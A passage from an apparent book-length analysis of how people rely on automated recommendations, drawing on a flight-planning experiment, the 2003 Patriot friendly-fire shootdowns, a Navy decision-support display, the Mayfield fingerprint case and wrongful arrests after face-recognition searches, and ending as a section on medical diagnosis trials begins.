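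Layton and colleagues object to explaining the poor choices as overreliance, which they consider too shallow a label to help designers. The word fits the outcome, since the pilots did follow the machine when it was wrong, but it suggests that they accepted its route blindly. A designer who believed this might simply add a reminder to consider other routes, even though most of these pilots had already considered them.

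Sketching did not guarantee a good choice either. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route built it leg by leg. At each navigation point he picked the leg that seemed furthest from the nearby storms, and he never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. While planning the first part of the flight, he was also looking at the forecast map, which showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, that were not yet there. These probably put him off going west. Another sketching pilot avoided the gap by flying east around the entire storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

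According to Smith and McCoy, the four pilots in the automatic group concluded in the debriefing that their choice had been very poor, after the researchers had asked them to evaluate the full range of possible routes. So the pilots seem to have had the knowledge to judge the eastern route correctly, although being asked about it again may have hinted that something was wrong with it. They might also have been more suspicious if the computer's poor proposal had come before its two good ones. In ordinary service, though, a poor proposal would usually follow many good ones.

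In Case 4, a single storm near Dallas lay on the route from Albuquerque to New Orleans and was moving slowly northeast. The computer's route north around it saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but broke a common rule of passing thunderstorms on the upwind side. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three stayed on the original route at a higher altitude. Seven of the automatic group took the computer's route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. A pilot could sensibly value the extra safety margin more than the time, so rejecting the proposal here was not underreliance.

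### The repeat with airline dispatchers

In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They kept the design identical to see how the computer's proposals affected another profession that does the same kind of planning.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, then drew on the results from both pilots and dispatchers to conclude that a recommendation that comes early in a person's own evaluation can influence how they assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. A poor recommendation can push them strongly towards a poor decision. The effect on assessment matters because people assess the situation before they compare solutions. A pilot who starts from a route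 with no forecast turbulence may come to see the problem as one of avoiding turbulence, and then judge every other route by how well it does that.

*Brittleness* is the tendency of a system to fail in situations that its model does not handle properly. Smith and colleagues say it can arise when designers fail to anticipate a situation, simplify the task to save money or time, misjudge how their system will behave, or make a mistake in building it. The usual protection is to have a person make the final decision, but this works only if the person can still recognise a poor recommendation after seeing it. Case 3 suggests that an early proposal can make this harder.

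### What the researchers would change

Smith and McCoy had already argued in their progress report that "keep the person in the loop" is too vague to guide a design. People working without help also make mistakes, so designers need to ask which situations will arise, how often, how the computer and the person will perform in each, and how serious the errors will be.

Cases 2 and 3 can illustrate the calculation. In Case 2, 40% of the sketching group incurred an eight-minute delay that the automatic group avoided, an average saving of 3.2 minutes per flight. In Case 3, the share of pilots who made the dangerous choice was 30 percentage points higher in the automatic group. Suppose that 99 proposals in 100 are as useful as the one in Case 2 and one is as harmful as the one in Case 3. Over 100 flights, the proposals save 99 × 3.2 ≈ 317 minutes and add 0.3 dangerous choices. They are worth having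 only if a dangerous choice is less bad than 317 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1,056 minutes of delay, or nearly 18 hours. Flying between two severe storms could easily be worse than that. Proposals that are nearly always helpful could therefore still do more harm than good, although the rates come from groups of ten and the result is only an illustration.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should find the best route of each kind, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and let the pilot choose. Showing the computer's two top-ranked routes might not give the pilot a real alternative, because the second could be the first with one navigation point changed. Similarly, the top two causes in a diagnosis could be slight variations on one fault.

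Planning software has moved in this direction. Kalitta Air's *Transforming Flight Planning* (2026) describes a tool that fully computes several routes at once, so dispatchers no longer have to compare estimates. More accurate figures should make the routes easier to compare, but whether the comparison is also fairer depends on which figures the screen includes.

Layton and colleagues hoped that having to choose among several routes would lead pilots to ask which was better if the forecast was wrong. They didn't test this, and Case 3 gives some reason for doubt, since nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group already had more than one kind of route to compare. If the screen had shown both routes with their turbulence but not the uncertainty about the storms, some pilots would probably have rejected the western route as they did before. Layton and colleagues also warned that people may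 fixate on the routes the computer offers and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of them is poor.

They wanted pilots to keep the tools for drawing their own routes, partly because pilots differ in what they value, as in Case 4. Such tools also let people amend a proposal, as some physicians have done with poor treatment advice, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Other recommendations were to make it obvious whether a map shows current or forecast weather, to animate the weather over the whole flight, and to have flight crews and dispatchers check each other's routes.

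Monitoring how often people accept proposals would not show whether these changes worked. The magazine Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from a planner called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in 2020. The dispatchers weren't approving everything, but the percentage doesn't show whether they rejected the right suggestions. A low acceptance rate would have been good in Case 3 but would have meant longer flights in Case 2.

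The recommendation that most directly addresses the error in Case 3 is an alert when a route passes too close to a developing storm. Alternatively, the computer could withhold such routes. An alert would have marked the eastern route for the automatic pilots and for the sketching pilot who had drawn it himself. But it would work only for dangers the designers had thought of, and in Case 1 these designers had overlooked how close their computer's route came to the storm.

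## Identifying aircraft: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and displays that show a second identity

The crew of an air defence battery may have only a minute to decide whether a radar contact is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft, whereas the pilots in the flight-planning experiment had time to draw a second route and compare it with the computer's. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot, a highly automated system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

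### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force Tornados was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile struck it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a British board of inquiry found.

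The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, was coming towards them. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent the object a coded signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

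The aviation news service FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time and had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. According to the Australian Army's website The Cove, three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification and its destruction, so the crew's minute may have been only part of the time someone had to catch the mistake.

The computer's programmers had written criteria for anti-radiation missiles that were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards this base met them. The board did not report a computer malfunction, but it thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Cove also asks how the system could have mistaken an aircraft flying in a pair for a missile.

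The IFF challenge tested the obvious alternative, that the object was a friendly aircraft. But the computer also used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for identifying missiles, so anyone who took it as further confirmation of the missile symbol would have been counting the same evidence twice.

The board concluded that the Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. It found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any challenge during the mission. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the engagement. The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code common to all coalition aircraft in Iraq, but it did not have the codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though if the Tornado's IFF had lost power completely, it would presumably not have answered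 in Mode 1 either.

Better evidence was available outside the battery, but the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The planners of the Tornado's route home could also have taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

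Training made these gaps more dangerous. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats more than those specific to Iraq, and spent little effort on identifying false alarms. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a simpler explanation from US Central Command officials, who said the system misidentified the aircraft because its transponder had failed. That is true but incomplete. A transponder failing silently is an ordinary fault, and it became fatal because the criteria, the rules of engagement and the training all gave so much weight to a missing reply.

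### Two accounts of the F/A-18

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier when Patriot missiles destroyed one of them near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the target as a ballistic missile. Accounts differ on how this led to a launch, and the differences matter for display design.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same missile, and the command centre ordered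 two launches.

Their growing confidence would have been justified if the reports had been independent. Suppose a battery mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. Two batteries with unrelated errors would both be wrong about one aircraft in a million. But if half of the errors come from something that affects both batteries, such as interference or a flaw in their shared software, both will be wrong about roughly one aircraft in 2,000. A shared mistake is then 500 times as likely as it would be with unrelated errors, so agreement between the batteries is much weaker evidence against a mistake than it appears.

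Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. According to him, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had tried to allow time to check targets by keeping launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at a target classified as a missile unless someone stops it, so he had in effect ordered them to fire. Hawley believes that the interceptor then searched for a missile that did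 not exist and found the F/A-18.

A display that kept a friendly aircraft visible as a possible identity might have slowed the operators' growing confidence if Central Command is right, but if Hawley is right, the director had not yet decided to fire and needed to see that "ready" meant "fire". Hawley adds that an Army board thought there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

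### A rare error that was common among the targets

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents, but it identified three weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share information well enough, which left a battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, and this suited heavy missile attacks better than the war they were fighting.

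Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The crews wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice, which was 18% of their 11 engagements. A crew about to fire needs this figure, because it is the chance that the target is a friendly aircraft. The rate per sortie, one in 20,500, makes the record look excellent but doesn't measure that chance.

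Even that figure combines two kinds of threat. The nine real missiles were ballistic, whereas the Tornado was misidentified as an anti-radiation missile. Success against ballistic missiles, including one engaged a day earlier by the battery that shot down the Tornado, was little evidence of how far to trust the anti-radiation symbol. A display could have shown crews a separate record for each class of threat, although early in a war those records would have contained very little.

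Specialists disagree about how much the software was to blame. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents, traces Patriot's failure to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. Hawley puts much more weight on how the Army used the system, saying that it trusted the automation naively, reduced crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War, and ignored his 1992 paper on these dangers. The British findings partly support both views. Developers could have tightened the criteria, but the missing codes, the missing radio equipment and the habit of firing early were not software faults.

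### A display that lists the assumptions

The US Navy had begun working on this problem after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air airliner over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was actually climbing. The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). One of its products was an experimental display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who together decide how to respond to a contact.

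Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe the errors that experienced officers made in simulated missions with existing equipment. The officers confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and recalled climbing contacts as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a contact throughout the scenario, whatever new information arrived. An analysis of how officers assessed situations found that 87% of the relevant exchanges involved matching what they saw to something familiar, and only 12% involved constructing a new explanation. This resembles the chess players' problem, except that a contact can change its behaviour after an officer has recognised it.

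One part of the new display, called "basis for assessment", was meant to counter this. According to *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, the computer tried to fit all the available data about a contact to each of a fixed set of conclusions, such as "threat" and "non-threat". When some data contradicted a conclusion, the computer added the assumptions that would explain the contradiction away. For any conclusion, officers could then see lists of the evidence for it, the evidence against it, and the assumptions they would have to accept.

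The lists give people new information, whereas adding "non-threat" beside "threat" does not when those are the only two answers. An assumption can also suggest a test. Morrison and colleagues give the example of a contact that is a threat only if it is carrying a weapon. The commander could send a friendly aircraft to look.

If a Patriot crew had used a similar display, it might have shown that the missile hypothesis for the Tornado assumed "no reply because it is not a friendly aircraft, rather than because of a faulty IFF". That would have given the crew a reason to ask whether the IFF equipment, which often failed, explained the missing reply. But the display could have listed the aircraft's position on a return route as counter-evidence only if somebody had given the battery that route. It could also compare only the conclusions its designers had included. If those were just "threat"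 and "non-threat", neither would describe a false track caused by interference, where no object is present.

Hutchins and colleagues expected the lists to reduce several biases. They cite some support from research with Army intelligence analysts, who were less prone to favour confirming evidence when displays explicitly showed uncertainty about the location of enemy units. But deciding whether to shoot is a different task from locating units on a map, so the Navy still had to test its own display.

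### What the Navy's test measured

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display with eight expert Navy teams in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which a ship's officers direct a battle. The researchers trained the teams on both sets of equipment and ran two practice scenarios first. Each team then completed four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual equipment and two with the new display added. Many contacts appeared in a short time, and a significant number were highly ambiguous. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and conditions.

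Experts noted once a minute where the commanding officers and tactical action officers were looking, and in 66% of these observations it was at the new display. With the display, teams communicated significantly less to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early in a scenario, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results are useful because the participants did this job professionally and each team was compared with itself, with and without the display.

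They don't show that listing evidence for rival identities helped. The display had six parts, and the researchers lacked the resources to assess them separately. Each of the three main results could have come from a different part:

- The teams may have needed to talk less because the display gave officers details that they would otherwise have had to request. By moving a cursor, for example, they could read what was known about a contact's radar without asking the electronic warfare operator.
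- They may have identified critical contacts earlier because the display ranked all contacts by priority and showed the latest alert for each.
- They may have taken more defensive actions because a "response manager" showed which actions the ship's orders required, and when.

Each of these explanations could be true even if nobody read the evidence against an assessment. One part of the tested display compared each contact with typical threats and non-threats, but the officers did not like it much or use it as intended. The designers dropped it from the next version, which also had a new map. Morrison and colleagues describe this later version in the most detail, although they tested the earlier one.

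The three measures also leave out the error that prompted the programme, which was firing on an airliner. More defensive action against a real threat is an improvement, but it does not show whether teams were less likely to make that error. Misidentifications at sea have continued. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic, so it would be wrong to treat the incident as a test of any one display.

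### Confidence takes time to read

A display can also show the system's confidence in each possible answer. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, cites two early studies of how displayed confidence affects decision time. Endsley and Kiris (1994) found that the way a system conveyed its confidence significantly affected how long people took to decide. Selcon (1990) found that when systems gave a confidence level for each of several recommendations, people took longer to decide if those levels were high.

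Selcon's result seems backwards, since a confident answer should be easier to accept. Perhaps several high-confidence recommendations are hard to choose between. Choosing between options marked 90% and 85% would then be harder than choosing between options marked 90% and 10%. If so, the gap between the top two figures matters as much as the top figure. But longer decisions are not necessarily worse, and the review does not report, for either finding, whether people chose correctly.

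In a later experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), described by the National Academies, people decided whether to follow an automated agent's recommendations. Adding information about the agent's uncertainty improved their rate of correctly rejecting bad advice by 14% and their rate of correctly following good advice by 2%, so it reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. However, the participants already had the agent's reasoning, and the result may not hold if people see only a percentage or must answer within seconds.

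### When there are only seconds

The designers of the TADMUS display did not expect officers to study lists of evidence in an emergency. Hutchins and colleagues put what officers needed for a quick decision to shoot or hold fire in the top half of the screen: a summary of the contact, a picture of its recent movements and the response manager. They put the evidence and assumptions in the lower half, for more detailed analysis. They considered recognition an efficient strategy for decisions that take several seconds to two minutes. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, and officers with the same time on a Navy ship with this display might not have read the lists.

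Waiting has a price that depends on how many real missiles are coming. Suppose that holding fire for a few more seconds saves a share *g* of the friendly aircraft that the system has misclassified, but lets through a share *d* of the real missiles. If there are two such aircraft for every nine missiles, as in the 2003 engagements, and losing an aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, waiting pays when

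2*g* > 9*d*.

A delay that saved 90% of the aircraft would then be worthwhile if it let through fewer than 20% of the missiles. In a heavy attack, with 100 missiles for the same two aircraft, the limit would fall to 1.8%. It would fall further if a missile could kill more people than an aircraft carries. Whether firing early is right can therefore depend on the war, which supports the Defense Science Board's complaint that the way the system operated was a poor match for Iraq.

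After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get approval when a ballistic missile is coming, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was protecting. If it had, the rule could have led to more deaths than the two shootdowns, even though it prevented a third mistaken launch.

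A less drastic approach is to slow people down only for doubtful contacts. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, tested this in a small experiment in which novices identified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. They had five imperfect clues, one of which the computer did not use. In one condition, they made every decision themselves. In another, they could override the computer's decisions, and in a third, the computer directed them to the aircraft whose clues conflicted most. The experiment compared all three with a computer working alone.

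Every arrangement that involved people did better than the computer alone when there were few aircraft. But when there were many, people could contribute fully only if the computer directed them to the doubtful cases. This suggests that showing a second identity for all 50 tracks on a busy screen would waste attention that a crew needs for two or three of them.

Such a display might not have saved the Tornado. The participants could do better than their computer because they had a clue it lacked, whereas the Patriot crew had little outside information. The Patriot's computer also had no obvious conflict to flag, because the flight path and the missing IFF reply both met its criteria for a missile. A machine can direct people only to the cases it rates as uncertain, so it can miss dangerous cases where all its evidence points to the same wrong answer.

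Crews can do some of the thinking before an engagement begins. The Army now trains operators on incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them how to question the system's classifications, although Hawley says that similar errors still occur in operational tests when events don't go as planned. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, which would give crews a reason to doubt a missile symbol, so they wouldn't have to think of one under pressure.

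The senior RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. With either, the Tornado's crew could have learned of the fault while they still had time to act on it. They would then have needed clear instructions for flying home without IFF, but the inquiry board found the existing ones misleading.

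## Fingerprint and face searches: when a candidate match ends an investigation

The Patriot crews saw one identity for each track, but fingerprint examiners who search a police database see up to twenty candidates and know that all of them may be wrong. If listing alternatives were enough to keep people from settling on a wrong answer, fingerprint work should be fairly safe.

A fingerprint search starts from a *latent print*, a mark that a finger has left on an object. An examiner marks places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and the computer compares their arrangement with the prints on file. It returns the most similar prints in order, each with a score. Face searches work in much the same way, starting from a photograph such as a still from a security camera. The score measures resemblance, not the probability that both images come from one person. The computer returns candidates even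 when the right person is not on file, and the list has no stated rate of containing the right person, so it is not a prediction set.

When the right person is not among the candidates, the correct answer is "none of these", and switching to another candidate only replaces one innocent person with another. In the earlier formula for the value of showing a runner-up, *s* (the share of the machine's errors in which the alternative is right) is therefore zero.

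### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of the fingerprints on the bag abroad through Interpol. The FBI attributed one of the prints to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attacks. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

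Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven points on the print and searched files covering more than 47 million people. Mayfield, whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager, came fourth on one list of 20, so Green did not simply accept the top answer. Once he decided that Mayfield matched, he stopped comparing the print with the others on that list, which was normal practice. Carrying on would not have led him to the right man, because the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian who was not in the database.

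Ten points had much the same arrangement on Mayfield's finger as on Daoud's, which is extremely unusual. This resemblance changed how Green read the latent print. He had coded seven points for the search before he saw Mayfield's prints, and afterwards he reinterpreted five of them. He now read three splits as endings and one ending as a split, and he moved another point by one ridge. Every change brought his reading of the print closer to Mayfield's. Comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of the five.

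Green also charted five features that do not exist on Daoud's finger, which raised the number of matching points from 10 to 15. A 12-point minimum, which some countries including Spain required, would therefore not have prevented the error. Unlike the chess players who missed the shorter win and had neglected the squares that mattered, Green studied the right evidence closely, but some of the features he charted came from the candidate print he was meant to be testing.

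The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's at all. Under FBI rules, a single difference without a valid explanation rules out an identification. Green attributed the difference to another finger, or another person, touching the same spot. But the ridges ran consistently across the gap, and the pressure was the same on both sides. The Office of the Inspector General found each of the examiners' explanations for the differences plausible on its own, but thought that an identification needing so many of them should have failed. A list of the required assumptions, like the one on the US Navy's experimental display, might have made that easier to see.

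Further opinions did not help. John Massey, who verified the match, knew that Green had already made it. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, agreed with them, although the upper left of the print had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Two colleagues noticed differences when they looked at the prints informally, but neither did a full examination. Mayfield's own lawyers then picked an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, from names the FBI laboratory recommended, and he told the court that the print was Mayfield's.

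The Office of the Inspector General saw Moses's agreement as a reason to doubt that pressure from colleagues had caused the error. That is reasonable, but his examination was not blind either. He later wrote that after finding eight matching points, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". All four examiners were also looking at the same misleading resemblance. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, as with the two Patriot batteries.

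### How Spanish police found Daoud

On 13 April the Spanish police laboratory reported a negative result for Mayfield. Its examiners had found many similarities, but the upper left of the print did not fit, and neither did the number of ridges between two points there. Two days later, before learning the full basis for the Spanish result, the FBI laboratory told colleagues it was "absolutely confident". Wieners flew to Madrid to present the FBI's case and came away expecting the Spanish to agree eventually, although they had promised only to look again.

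The Spanish examiners rejected the match to Mayfield a month before they had another candidate. Daoud's name came from ordinary police work. On 3 April several suspects blew themselves up during a raid on a block of flats, and police found documents with his name in the debris. His fingerprints were on file because of an immigration violation. In mid-May the examiners matched the latent print to his right middle finger, including the part at the upper left, and three teams and an outside expert confirmed the match.

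Meanwhile, FBI agents had watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. They found nothing that linked him to the bombings and no record of recent foreign travel. This could have made them doubt the fingerprint match, but they looked for ways it could still be right. They considered whether he had travelled under a false name, or had touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Spain. They arrested him on 6 May, after reporters began asking about an American suspect, and he spent two weeks in jail.

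The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they identified him. By the time the Spanish objected, they had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about a suspect without that background.

The FBI did not immediately accept the right answer. When Daoud's prints arrived on 19 May, Wieners was quickly persuaded, but two other examiners suggested that the lower part of the print was Mayfield's and the upper part Daoud's. On 24 May the laboratory withdrew the identification of Mayfield, but declared the print useless for identifying anyone. It did not formally name Daoud until July. Green said that nothing in the final overnight review had convinced him that he had made a mistake. Trained examiners reacted this way even when they had the right answer and the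 evidence for it, so showing a second candidate on a screen may not do much to change the minds of people who have already settled on a match.

### Why a bigger database produces better lookalikes

Some members of an expert panel that the FBI convened blamed overconfidence in the search system. The Office of the Inspector General disagreed, because the system had supplied a list rather than one name, and Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. This is a fair defence of Green, but a search can mislead even an examiner who isn't overconfident in it, because it picks out the prints that most resemble the latent print. If the right person isn't in the database, those are the prints an examiner is most likely to mistake for a match.

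Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in 50 million has a finger similar enough to Daoud's to cause a false match. If police find a suspect through other evidence, the chance that he has such a finger is one in 50 million. If they search the prints of 47 million people, the chance of finding at least one such person is about 61%. The same ten matching points are therefore much weaker evidence against a suspect found by a search than against one found in another way.

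Ken Smith, an examiner, spent 14 years on a professional board that investigated mistakes. He told the Office of the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one involving candidates from computer searches. These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct identifications made with and without computer searches.

### Does a candidate's place on the list matter?

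In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), 23 working fingerprint examiners took part in an experiment without knowing it. Each examiner received 160 latent prints as part of their normal casework. Each print came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates, and the examiners had to judge every candidate, making 55,200 comparisons in total. Most lists did not include the true match. In the others, the researchers put it first, near the top, near the bottom or last.

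The examiners failed to identify the true match in 502 of 1,832 comparisons, or 27%. Its position in the list made no significant difference overall, and they missed it 26% of the time both when it came first and when it came last. When they decided quickly, however, they were more likely to miss a match lower down the list than one at the top. They also spent longer on the match when it came first, but in a later experiment with new prints, position had no significant effect on the time they took.

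Examiners made only 49 false identifications in the experiment, and most involved the first or second candidate. In 37 of them, the examiner had marked more than one match on the same list, so these errors may have been slips such as double clicks. The other 12 also mostly involved candidates near the top. Dror and Wertheim conclude that rank itself influenced the examiners, because some chose a wrong candidate near the top when the true match was further down.

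That doesn't quite follow, because the software had ranked the other candidates by similarity. The best lookalikes were also near the top, and an examiner could have mistaken them for a match in any position. A second experiment is more informative because the researchers shuffled some of the lists. Its 31 false identifications were again concentrated near the top, even when the analysis allowed for the shuffling. But the researchers did not report the shuffled lists separately, and 31 errors are few to divide among several conditions.

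Dror and Wertheim stop short of recommending the obvious remedy, which is to shuffle every list and hide the scores. Most true matches come first in ordinary searches, so examiners may be right to spend more time at the top of the list, and shuffling would deprive them of useful information.

The examiners seem to have required strong evidence before accepting a match, since they missed more than a quarter of the true matches but hardly ever accepted a false one. Their low rate of false matches may not carry over to a case like Mayfield's, because the candidates came from a file of just over 3,000 sets of prints. The FBI's files covered more than 15,000 times as many people and would have contained much closer lookalikes.

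### Scores and criminal records in face searches

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested whether a machine's score changes how people see a face. The researchers asked 149 adults online to compare a security-camera image of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent, and to choose one or "none of them". They randomly gave the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84.

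On a seven-point similarity scale, people rated the face marked 98 at 4.2 on average, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. But the marked scores did not affect whom they accused, and they chose the face with each score about a third of the time. The face marked 98 also always came first, so the order could explain its higher rating.

Overall, 74% of the participants accused one of the three candidates. The scores may not be the reason, because nobody did the task without them. The real robber was never among the candidates, so the experiment also can't show whether an accurate score would have helped people find him.

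Personal information had a stronger effect on whom people accused, although its effect on the similarity ratings was weaker and not quite statistically significant. In a second task with different faces, the researchers randomly described one man as having past convictions for similar crimes, one as being in prison at the time of the crime and one as a Coast Guard veteran. Of the 84 people who accused someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions and 26% chose the man who had been in prison and could not have done it. Many had probably not read the descriptions carefully, as only 21 of the 149 participants answered at least five of six questions about the candidates correctly.

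Professionals would presumably pay more attention, but many people who run face searches have little training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government audit that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through a face search, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The document the state police sent to the Detroit police stated in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.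 Kashmir Hill made the case public in The New York Times that June.

The police had skipped several simple checks. They had not asked Williams where he was at the time of the theft, looked for location data from his phone or found out whether he owned clothes like the thief's. He later worked out that he had been driving home from work and had posted a video from his car.

Their only check was to show six photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams. But she had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only in the same video. Even an eyewitness would have been a poor check. The computer had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so anyone who remembered the thief's face was likely to find him the most familiar of the six. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was innocent and eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after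 a face search and a photo line-up in which the victim picked her.

In January 2025 The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face searches. More have come to light since, including the arrest of Trevis Williams in New York, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. The real total is probably higher, because police do not always tell defendants that they used a face search.

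### When is a second piece of evidence independent?

Defenders of these systems reply, with good reason, that they also produce useful leads, and that the mistake is treating a lead as proof. In 2018 police in Maryland used a face search to identify a man who had killed five people at a newspaper office and would not give his name. He was already in custody, and they needed only his identity. In Detroit, a few phone calls could have cleared Williams before his arrest.

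But the document in Williams's case already carried the recommended warning, and the police arrested him anyway. Newer rules therefore restrict what police can do with a lead. Under a June 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting them in a line-up. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 likewise bars police from using a face search as the only basis for probable cause.

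A rule against relying on the search alone would not have protected Mayfield, because the FBI never treated the computer's list as proof. Its examiners turned a candidate into an identification, and the case then formally rested on the judgement of several experts. The Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners record what they see in a latent print before they look at any candidate, and that the FBI adopt verification by people who do not know the first examiner's answer. Recording the latent print first would have exposed Green's five changes. Blind verification would remove the influence of a colleague's opinion, but the verifier would still see the same ten matching points.

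Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who cannot be guilty, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. If an examiner chose one of them, the choice would clearly be a mistake. This would help measure how often examiners accept a lookalike when the right person is missing, which ordinary casework rarely reveals.

A detective with a single candidate can test any further evidence by asking whether it would probably have come out differently if the candidate were only a lookalike. Phone records, height and an alibi pass that test, but a line-up or another expert's comparison of the same two images mostly does not.

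## Doctors shown one answer or several: trials on skin lesions and sepsis

Doctors often have to choose a diagnosis or treatment before any independent check is available, so the way a machine presents its possible answers may matter more to them than to a detective, who can often wait for phone records before acting on a match. Two large trials seem to support opposite designs. In the skin lesion trial, doctors did best when they saw a probability for every possible diagnosis. In the sepsis trial, doctors did best when they saw a single recommended treatment, and those who saw a list of two or three options did about as well as doctors with no help.

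### Seven probabilities for a skin lesion

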